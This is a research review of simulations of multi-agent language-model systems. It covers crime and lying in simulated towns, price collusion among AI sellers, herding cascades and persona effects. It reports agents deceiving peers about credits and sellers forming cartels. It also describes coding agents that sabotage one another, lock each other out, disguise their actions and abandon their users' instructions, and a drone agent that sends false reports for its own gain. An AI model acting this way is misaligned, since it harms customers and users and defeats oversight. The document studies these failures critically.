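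| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

If each model had kept the rate from its own town, the mixed town would have had roughly 385 violations. The breakdown by agent shows 237, which suggests that the single-model towns exaggerated the hazard. But if the web page's figure of 352 is correct, most of that gap disappears.

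The increase for Claude comes from three acts in 8,168 actions. Kade, the risk researcher, committed all three on the tenth day, against a Gemini agent called Flora that had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once, which would not count as a crime under the paper's definition, and stole from it twice.

In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. If its underlying violation rate had been the same in both towns, the chance of this would have been about 26%, and higher if the three acts count as one episode. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no crimes either, so the difference may well be real. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation is a simpler explanation. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so an agent with the same tendencies had no reason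 to retaliate there. Crimes against agents that had done nothing to Kade would be better evidence of learning.

The drop for Grok is much harder to attribute to chance. At the Grok-only town's rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed ten. However, the mix of roles was also different. The Grok-only rate is an average over all ten roles, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were threatening and stealing from each other within 90 minutes of the start. In the mixed town, Gemini agents had those two roles.

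Akkil and colleagues reply that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07% of actions when run on Claude and 3.6% when run on Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed town and the Grok figure from the Grok town, so the comparison changes both the model and the town. They also describe the mixed town inconsistently, crediting a "low-violation majority" with restraining its Grok agents but elsewhere saying its Claude agents were exposed to a "high-violation majority".

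The Grok town was also short-lived, so its average covers only about four days of rapid retaliation. The published logs would allow a fairer comparison of the same three roles over the same first days in both towns.

For Gemini, the differences within the mixed town were larger than the difference between towns. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%, although all three ran on the same model. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. Flora's record is uncertain, though, because the paper's table lists 28 acts of arson and its appendix lists 56.

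All these figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but do not report how much the figures varied. They present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. A direct test would run the mixed town several times with the models in different roles. Replacing only Flora's model would show whether Kade still turned to theft without an arsonist in town.

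### Deception in the town without crime

The Claude town had no crimes but the most verified deception. Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flagged possible lies, which Akkil and colleagues then checked against the credit ledger and other logs. In a typical case, an agent told several peers it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the ledger showed it had credits left. The researchers confirmed 18 deceptive messages in the Claude town. They set aside another 11 flags from two declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to test how others would respond.

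The total partly reflects how long the Claude agents lived and how the audit counted. The audit counted a lie told to five peers five times, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town had 0.12 verified deceptions per agent per day, and the Grok town had at least 0.10, since its four cases came from ten agents that lasted about four days.

Ten of the 12 verified deceptions in the mixed town came from Gemini agents, and none came from Claude agents. Someone who ran only the mixed town would have missed a failure that appeared in the Claude-only population. But the mixed town had just two Claude agents, so the lack of deceptions from them could easily be luck.

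The figure for the Gemini town is the least certain, because the judge and the agents came from the same model family. The audit confirmed only five deceptions there, even though the town had the most crime. The audit could remove false accusations, as it did for seven of the 28 flags in the mixed town, but it could not find lies that the judge did not flag. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed more lies in the Gemini town. Running judges from other families over the same logs, and checking their flags against the ledger, would give some idea of how many it missed.

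## Whether mixing models prevents collusion in simulated markets

Emergence World compared one mixture of models with four single-model towns. Researchers have tried many more combinations in simulated markets, where the hazard is collusion, in which sellers keep prices high instead of competing. Sellers that run on the same model might collude more easily, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. If so, mixing models would be a simple way to prevent collusion.

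### A repeated pricing game

In the game behind most of these experiments, every seller sets a price in each round without knowing what the others will charge. Cheaper sellers attract more customers, and some people buy nothing if all the prices are high. Suppose that two sellers face 100 potential customers per round and that each unit costs them $1. The demand formula from two of the studies below gives these profits per round:

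| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

At $1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone, which makes this the competitive price. At $1.92, the monopoly price, their combined profit is as high as possible, but each could earn more for a round by undercutting the other. But the other seller would probably respond by cutting its own price. If it went back to $1.47 for good, the seller that undercut first would gain about $7 once and lose about $11 in every later round. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high because they expect such a response, without agreeing to do so.

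The threat works only on patient sellers. Let δ be the value a seller places today on a dollar of profit in the next round. Undercutting doesn't pay if

δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.4.

Both sellers have to be at least this patient, because either can start a price war. With four sellers, an undercutter can take customers from three rivals, so the threshold rises above one-half.

### When every seller runs on the same model

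In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model sellers quickly reached high prices on their own, partly to avoid price wars.

Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents in a pricing game with identical wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, one offered in the first round to coordinate which agent covered which niche, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they read a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny.

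The private messages are clear evidence of a cartel. The matched prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, if they competed fiercely. Anthropic calls the result collusion but does not report how high the prices were or how many times it ran the game. Every seller was Claude, so the runs can't show whether sharing a model mattered.

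Models from different developers can also make deals on prices if they can talk, although the deals were unreliable in a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices once they learned that they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all the runs, Claude broke eleven truces, GPT two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

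### Differences in patience and information

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced one difference between sellers at a time. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and saw up to 100 past rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. Each set-up had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

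Two patient sellers, whose prompts set the discount factor δ to 0.95, settled at about $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. Two sellers that valued only the current round (δ = 0) settled at the competitive price. When a patient seller was paired with an impatient one, the price averaged $1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. The drop from $1.80 fits the theory, since an impatient seller has no reason to fear a future price war. But the theory predicts that collusion should collapse completely in a mixed pair, and the price stayed above the competitive level.

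Hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient sellers had a larger effect, lowering the average price to $1.58, 7% above the competitive level. A seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. In the example above, if a rival noticed only half of all cuts, the patience needed for collusion would rise from about 0.4 to nearly 0.6. In one run, the seller with less information held its price at about $1.60 while the other learned to undercut it at $1.55.

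Every seller in both experiments ran on the same DeepSeek model, so the strength of collusion in a single-model population can depend heavily on the sellers' goals and data. A more extreme mixture paired the language model with Q-learning, an older method that learns prices by trial and error. None of those 20 runs settled, and prices ended 2% or 8% above the competitive level, depending on whether the Q-learning agent had stopped learning.

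Collusion can be more profitable at a lower price. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, five runs each, prices averaged $2.31 with two patient sellers and $2.00 with one patient and one impatient seller. Both prices are above the monopoly price. At $2.31, so many customers leave that each seller would earn barely more than at the competitive price, while profits at $2.00 would be close to the maximum. The difference in patience therefore lowered prices for customers and probably raised the sellers' profits.

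Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. However, they measured all three markups against the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. By the same demand formula, it is about $1.33 for four sellers and $1.31 for five, so the actual markups were about 23% and 15%. The five sellers' prices never settled, but even the lowest was well above the competitive price.

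### A larger model and a smaller one

Keppo and colleagues mixed models in one set-up, pairing the 32-billion-parameter seller with a 14-billion-parameter version. The two sellers settled at a price of $1.78, almost as high as two large models did, but took 458 rounds on average instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the high price to one seller leading and the other following. Sellers that can't talk can find a common price more easily if one holds steady while the other adjusts. In the run they describe, the larger model averaged $1.82 over the first 344 rounds and changed its price 48 times. The smaller one changed its price 83 times and gradually moved into the range of $1.80 to $1.85.

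The larger model then dropped to about $1.75 and stayed there. By the demand formula, it would earn about 15% more than a rival at $1.80, so the supposed leader ended up undercutting its rival. The evidence for these roles is also weak, because it comes from a single run and the agents' stated reasons. Without a market of two copies of the smaller model for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the smaller model was following or would have priced that way anyway. Both models are small versions of DeepSeek-R1, so their success at colluding is little evidence about models from different developers.

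### Models from different developers

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested such pairs in a different kind of market, where two sellers chose how much of two products to supply. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each seller largely leaving one product to the other. Each run got a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two models, with 15 runs per pairing.

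In the runs without any measures against collusion, average collusion scores were 2.80 to 3.20 for same-model pairs and 2.93 to 3.60 for mixed pairs. GPT paired with Gemini had the highest average, although each averaged below 3 when paired with a copy of itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that mixing models is not a major influence on collusion. However, half of the runs already had the top score, which left little room for an increase, and the scale does not measure which seller profited.

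Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured both in the pricing game with four sellers. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee tested every single-model market, every market with two sellers on one model and two on another, and a market with one seller on each model. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

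In the table, the collusion index is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. The expected index is the average for the same models in their own markets. The customer index is 0 if customers do as badly as under a monopoly and 1 if they do as well as under competition.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Expected index | Runs that settled (of 20) | Customer index |
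|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 19 | −0.19 |
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 19 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 14 | 0.76 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 0 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.91 |
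| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.94 |

The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This agrees with Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' findings. It is also plausible in theory, because sellers can profit from matching a rival's price whatever model set it. Even different models therefore have a reason to converge, a convergence that Ballestero and colleagues call strategic monoculture.

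But the average combines effects in opposite directions. Collusion was higher than expected when Gemini joined Claude or DeepSeek, and lower when Claude joined DeepSeek or GPT. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices and to when they largely stopped changing them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell over the first 30 rounds, and then Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting. Gemini started highest, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. DeepSeek often undercut its rivals in the early rounds, which brought Claude's prices down before they settled.

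The differences for individual mixtures are uncertain. On Lee's main test, none of the seven differences is significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though the drop in the four-model market is significant on a second test. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs.

The high prices also may not have been tacit collusion. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. With so little retaliation, inertia may explain the high prices better than fear of a price war. Four of the 20 Gemini-only runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A single-model market can hide how easy such prices are to exploit, because when all the copies stop adjusting their prices at about the same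 time, none is left to undercut the others.

### Who profits and who pays

DeepSeek undercut Gemini in their shared market, where its sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. The six-cent gap shifted profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, by about a quarter of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee says the same order held in the market with all four models, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the seller that raised the price would find Gemini, which gained less from collusion than any model except GPT.

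GPT mainly affected stability. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep even Gemini's market from settling. Mixtures without GPT settled about as often as single-model markets.

Mixing looks much better when judged by results for customers than by the collusion index. The customer index averages 0.55 across Lee's seven mixed markets and 0.17 across the four single-model ones. In six of the seven mixtures, customers did better than the average of the corresponding single-model markets. In the seventh, which combined Gemini and Claude, they did about as badly as that average.

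Most of the improvement is in markets with GPT. When all the sellers were GPT, prices drifted to an average of 2.62. At that price, customers paid more than a cartel would charge, yet sellers earned less than the competitive profit. An index based on profit shows no collusion in that market, so the lower prices from mixing don't register as an improvement. Lee doesn't test whether the overall difference for customers is significant. Some of it could not last in a real market, because prices in five of the mixed runs with GPT ended up below cost.

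### Why "heterogeneous" is too coarse a label

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by making one seller less able to notice a price cut or giving it less reason to fear a price war. When they gave the sellers models of different sizes, both sellers remained patient and informed, and prices stayed high. Lee, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, gave all sellers the same goal and information and changed only the model, so the results depended on each model's pricing habits.

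Sellers can become leader and follower even when they run on the same model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired two Gemini 3 Flash agents. One saw the full price history and named a single price each round. The other saw a summary and gave probabilities for a range of prices. Both settled near the highest price allowed, but the second agent sometimes charged slightly less and earned 66% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. When the researchers hid the rival's price from the second agent, the market price fell by about a quarter, but that agent's share of the profit rose to 71%. The seller that undercut its rival here had less information, while in Keppo and colleagues' example it had more, so an information gap does not determine who profits. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once.

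Evidence from real markets can be misread in the same way. Assad and colleagues studied German gas stations and found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Keppo and colleagues suggest from this that collusion may need similar algorithms. But the finding shows only that both stations needed an algorithm, which could have been different for each.

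Calling a market heterogeneous is of little use without details of what differed and who gained or lost. A Claude-only market would become equally mixed whether half its sellers switched to Gemini or to DeepSeek. But in Lee's runs, the customer index was 0.21 with Claude alone, −0.01 with Claude and Gemini, and 0.69 with Claude and DeepSeek.

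## Differences in prompts, goals, tools and memory

The patient and impatient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' markets ran on the same model, and a difference in their instructions alone changed the price. Copies of one model can also differ in their tools and memory. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that it is hard to tell from averages how much such differences matter to a group.

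Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

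In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

More variety can make a crowd more dangerous. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and spread the thresholds around it in a bell curve. As the curve widened, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. It then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2, because enough people now had low thresholds to set off everyone else.

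### Copying a risky action

Suppose that 100 coding agents can see one another's work, and that each will skip a slow security check once a certain number of others have skipped it. If the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, that number is roughly the same for all of them. If it is 1, no agent skips the check first, and the simulation shows no problem. But if one agent's prompt tells it to meet a deadline no matter what, that agent may skip the check before any other does, and the other 99 will then follow.

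Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give nearly the same example for people and show that randomness can supply the missing first mover. They replaced Granovetter's fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people occasionally joined too early or too late. At Granovetter's tipping point, only a quarter of the cascades in groups of 100 reached nearly everyone when thresholds were fixed, but all of them did with a little randomness. In groups of ten, the outcome remained hard to predict.

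Language models also choose partly at random. If each of the 100 coding agents had a 0.1% chance per round of skipping the check unprompted, the chance of at least one doing so within 50 rounds would be about 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). In a short run with few agents, the cascade could easily fail to appear.

Real agents seem to produce cascades. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) set up 17 separate populations of agents on each of 13 models. The agents took turns picking four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. When agents could not see earlier recommendations, random halves of a population favored nearly the same songs. When they saw running totals of recommendations, populations on the same model settled on different hits. In these populations, the first 30 agents' choices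 usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that chose alone did.

More capable models generally herded less. When songs were listed by popularity, GPT-5 agents strayed from their independent choices about as far as people had in a similar experiment, while Gemma 3 4B agents strayed more than eight times as far. Each agent had its own demographic details and favorite genres, but this variety did not prevent herding. There was no run without these personas, so the experiment does not show whether they reduced it. Choosing a popular song is also much less serious than skipping a security check, so these results do not show how readily agents would copy a risky action.

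### Prompts and personas

Early attempts to get more varied answers from one model had little success. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had five models review 742 books and compared their reviews with those by readers on Goodreads. The average tone of readers' reviews ranged from very negative to very positive from book to book, while the chat version of Llama 2 was strongly positive about most of the books. Changing the sampling settings, or asking the model to write as one of ten named people, did not restore the variety of the human reviews.

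Tests on newer models are somewhat more encouraging. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and measured how much the opinions in their answers differed. A single sentence giving the model an occupation, such as schoolteacher, increased variety in all seven models and produced most of the total gain in most of them. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase variety further, and reduced it in three models. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

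Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested 1,144 much more detailed personas, each with 26 characteristics. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test in character. For seven of the models, the answers clustered more tightly than those of 2,058 real people. The eighth model's answers were evenly spread but mostly outside the human range. Adding more personas did not increase the variety, so the lack of it comes from the models rather than from too small a sample.

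Extra role-play training did not solve the problem either. One model trained this way gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality questions. The same model used the widest range of answers on a set of moral dilemmas, so a population can be uniform on one task and varied on another. Even on the dilemmas, a persona's assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

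In their review of social simulations, Wu and colleagues distinguish the variety that researchers assign to agents from the variety that agents show in their behavior. Ballestero and colleagues found that the two differed when they gave models personas based on 50 of their human subjects. When the goal was to give different answers, the models still matched one another significantly more often than people did.

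Personas seem to work better when they specify what an agent should do. *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026) describes ten simulated fans chatting during an online concert. Without personas, each fan sent about 32 messages per session, the maximum. With personas, their averages ranged from 9.2 to 31.8, and the fans whose prompts let them respond to every cue sent the most. For a hazard simulation, an instruction such as "approve a change only after running the tests" is probably a more useful way to distinguish two agents than their ages or hobbies.

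A small change in wording can also have a large effect on a whole system. Huang and colleagues passed a medical case along a chain of five agents. The second agent proposed the correct treatment, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, proposed a wrong one. When the last two agents' prompts did not mention the doctor's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, the plan was wrong in all ten, even though the prompts warned that authorities can be mistaken.

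Huang and colleagues call this failure deterministic, which goes beyond the evidence. If the true failure rate were 74%, all ten runs would fail about 5% of the time. All the runs also used the same clinical case. But the contrast between the two prompts is much too large to be chance, and a simulation using only one of them would have made the chain look either safe or bound to fail.

Their evidence on pricing prompts is weaker. Sellers colluded in three of five runs when the prompt gave them a patient, long-term persona, and in none when it only advised them to value long-term returns. If the two prompts had the same effect, all three collusive runs would still fall under the same prompt one time in six.

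### Sampling temperature

Raising the temperature makes a model choose its less likely options more often. For a choice that depends on a single word, the probability of each option is proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature and p is the option's probability at a temperature of 1. If an agent waits with probability 95% and acts with probability 5% at a temperature of 1, these probabilities become 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1.5, and 99.7% and 0.3% at 0.5.

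Temperature changes how often any of the copies goes first, but they all still have the same probabilities, so none is consistently bolder than the rest. A prompt, however, can create an agent that always goes first.

The evidence on how much temperature matters is mixed. Yao found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on the variety of opinions. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of how models punish unfairness, found that two DeepSeek models gave highly similar outputs at temperature zero. But in Begin and colleagues' test, copies' errors were much less correlated at the higher temperature.

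These findings can all be right, because the effect of temperature depends on the choice the model faces. By the formula, temperature hardly matters when a model is almost certain of its answer or when its options are already equally likely, and it matters most in between. Yao also measured differences in meaning, which can stay small even when the wording varies.

According to *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), text starts to become incoherent by the time the temperature is high enough to break a consensus. In an agent simulation, this could produce broken commands, and the resulting failures would be false alarms for any system that runs at normal settings.

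### Incompatible goals

Different goals can set copies of the same model against one another. Anthropic told three agents running on the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours, and ran 120 such episodes with each model.

On every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disrupted one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised what they were doing. The sabotage became more aggressive over time.

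The episodes ended differently depending on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or were never settled. In other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up.

Harm could still occur in episodes that ended in a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others before making peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Those users might well consider this a failure too. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its own language.

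The experiment exposed a serious hazard without mixing models. If all three agents had been given the same target language, they would have had much less to fight about, and the hazard could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic does not report such a comparison, however, and the goals were only part of the cause. The agents also had enough control over the server to lock one another out, and they did not know about one another at the start. Changing either condition might have prevented much of the sabotage.

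The 98% figure also applies only to groups in which all three agents are Mythos 5. A truce requires all three to agree, so replacing one with an Opus 4.6 agent could make truces much rarer.

### Incentives and the mix of roles

Agents with the same goal can face different incentives. In another test by Huang and colleagues, three agents needed 30 hours of computing time in total, but only 20 were available at a low price. After finishing a stage of its job, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue. When this move was free, the agents that had started first and third tended to help each other finish cheaply, and the second could not complete its job. When the move cost $80, the alliance was brief and fewer runs ended this way.

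All three agents had the same job, budget and aim. They differed only in their place in the queue, which decided who was left out. There were few runs, but a designer can easily change a condition like the fee in a real system.

The number of agents in each role can matter as much as the roles themselves. In a debate about a faulty phone, analysts who had read customer reviews favored the wrong repair, and engineers who had examined the software favored the right one. A moderator made the final decision. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favored the right repair switched to the wrong one in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, a moderator that initially favored the wrong repair switched to the right one in three of four runs.

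The moderator thus tended to follow the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In a simulation with more engineers than analysts, this tendency would look like good judgment.

### Tools and permissions

A role in a prompt does not limit what an agent can do unless the software enforces it. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse with one agent to pick items and another to pack them, but the software let either agent do both jobs. The packer lost points while it waited for items. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs, and on GPT-4o mini it never did. Testing only GPT-4o mini would not have shown that letting the packer pick items mattered.

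Unequal access to information can also turn similar agents into adversaries. In another test, two drones explored a grid with instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own second. Only one could see the map, and the other depended on its reports. In eight runs, 72 of 128 reports were false. In one run, the drone that could see the map understated the value of a good location and took it for itself in the next round. The test included no runs in which both drones could see the map, but they would have had little to gain from lying in such a run.

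These experiments changed what agents could do or see. There is much less evidence about agents with different tools for the same job, such as two search engines or two code checkers. Yao lists tool use and memory among the factors that the opinion experiment did not test. So it is unclear how much variety a designer gains by giving copies of one model different tools.

### Shared sources as a common cause

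A shared tool can make agents fail together even if they run on different models. Suppose five agents on five models use the same database to check payments. Each independently misjudges 2% of payments. For another 1%, the database is out of date, so all five agents misjudge the payment. The chance that all five make independent mistakes on the same payment is about 3 in a billion (0.02⁵), so nearly every failure shared by all five comes from the database.

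Replacing the models would not reduce that 1%. Adding a second database that fails independently would help a lot if the agents flagged any payment on which the two disagreed, because both would be out of date for only one payment in 10,000.

Huang and colleagues tested how a shared source affected a group of agents judging a news story. Seven agents searched quickly and found a false story from popular outlets, while three searched more carefully and found a correction in obscure ones. The popular outlets' reports also had far more views and likes than the correction. After five rounds, a summarizing agent wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs.

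The seven agents' agreement was little better evidence than one agent's opinion, because they relied on the same sort of source. The misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' markets affected three different models similarly. In the news test, the agents could also see one another's judgments, so conformity may have added to the problem. Huang and colleagues suggest limiting the combined weight of closely related sources, which would address the shared source but not the conformity.

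### Accumulated memory

Agents that start identical can become different as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could coordinate. The agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaws. By contrast, assigning roles in advance had made little difference in Anthropic's game-building swarms.

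The task probably encouraged specialization. A separate agent checked whether each reported flaw was new, so agents gained nothing by repeating each other's work. The agents that built so many ray tracers and compilers could also communicate, but they apparently had no such reason to avoid duplicating work.

With Mythos Preview, the group of 45 agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. The comparison is uneven because the group processed about four times as much text and found roughly half its flaws outside the assigned parts. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws. Anthropic treats this overlap as small and describes the methods as largely complementary, but it is more than half of what the separate agents found.

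An agent's prompt can outweigh its experience. Huang and colleagues gave a chain of three trading agents the main goal of protecting a client's money and the secondary goal of following the client's instructions, which were never to sell. The news then got steadily worse, but in four of six runs the agents did not sell in any of the four trading rounds. Because the agents in those runs held despite the bad news, different histories would have made little difference to what they did.

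A researcher could separate the effect of memory from that of the prompt by pausing a simulation, swapping two agents' memories and resuming it. If a cautious agent becomes reckless after receiving a reckless agent's memory, with its prompt and tools unchanged, the difference in the two agents' behavior came from their memories.

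## What scale costs and what cheaper agents leave out

Changing agents' memories, prompts or tools one at a time takes many runs, and every run costs money. The cost of a study is roughly

cost = agents × decisions per agent × tokens per decision × price per token × replicates × conditions.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. Suppose 1,000 agents make 500 decisions each, and each decision uses 5,000 tokens, mostly to read instructions, memory and recent events. One run then uses 2.5 billion tokens, which costs $2,500 at an average price of $1 per million tokens and $25,000 at $10. Comparing four populations with ten replicates each takes 40 runs, or $100,000 at the lower price.

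Short questions are far cheaper. Itkin paid $0.67 for about 6,000 decisions by a DeepSeek model, and at that rate 500,000 decisions would cost about $56. But for each decision, the model answered a self-contained question about one household's work and spending. An agent in a long simulation also has to read what has happened so far.

### When cost grows faster than the population

Doubling the number of agents doubles the cost only if tokens per decision stay the same. If every agent reads a 100-token message from every other agent before it acts, 1,000 agents each read about 100,000 tokens per decision. A 500-step run then uses about 50 billion tokens, and doubling the population quadruples the cost. Memory also increases tokens per decision as a run gets longer. An agent that adds 100 tokens to its history at each step and rereads all of it averages about 25,000 tokens of history per decision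 over 500 steps.

More links between agents can also mean more model calls. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He et al., 2025) compared six networks of 1,000 agents in which each of the sender's neighbors used a model call to update its opinion after every message. Agents had 2 to 6 neighbors on average in the sparse networks and about 54 in the dense ones, so a typical message required at least nine times as many calls in a dense network. After 20 simulated days, 49–64% of agents in the dense networks were skeptics, compared with 35–39% in the sparse ones. Cutting links to save money could therefore remove the outcome a researcher is looking for.

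Designers can keep the cost per agent steady by limiting what each agent reads, as a social media feed does. Limiting what an agent reads also limits which other agents can influence it.

### How the largest simulations save work

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social media platform with one million agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The experiment took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors (GPUs). It was feasible largely because an ordinary agent had only a 1% chance of becoming active at each of the 60 steps, and inactive agents made no decisions. The million agents therefore took only about 600,000 turns, not many more than the 500,000 decisions in the example with 1,000 agents.

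About 55% of the ordinary agents never acted (0.99^60), and only about 2% acted three or more times. That may be realistic for a platform that most people rarely post on. But a hazard that requires an agent to make several decisions in a row has far fewer than a million chances to appear in such a run.

GPUs also work more efficiently when they process many requests together (batching). In smaller OASIS runs on four GPUs, a step took 0.33 minutes with 100 agents, 0.83 minutes with 1,000 and 15 minutes with 10,000. The first tenfold increase in agents made a step only about 2.5 times as long, probably because the GPUs had spare capacity, but the second made it 18 times as long. With 10,000 agents, the agents objected more strongly to false posts that started with a dislike, an effect that was not visible with 100 agents. However, 100 agents wrote only 14 comments per step, so the effect may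 have been present but too hard to detect.

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 10,000 city residents who traveled, worked, shopped and talked, with about 500 interactions per agent per day. To reach this scale, they spread groups of agents across several processes and machines. Agents in a group share network connections, because a separate set for each agent would exhaust the available ports. They can also send requests without waiting for one another. Piao and colleagues also put GenSim, another general-purpose platform, in the class of more than 10,000 agents.

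*A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested AgentSociety with up to 30,000 agents on 24 A800 GPUs. Each agent made about one call per step to Qwen2.5 7B, another small model. A step covered five simulated minutes and took about 252 seconds to run. At that speed, one simulated day would take about 20 hours and use about 3.5 billion tokens.

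That is cheap for 30,000 agents because a call used only about 410 tokens. The agents also hardly communicated. In each step, the whole population made about 71 calls to the messaging system and about 227,000 to the simulated city. The test is therefore weak evidence about the cost of running agents that talk constantly.

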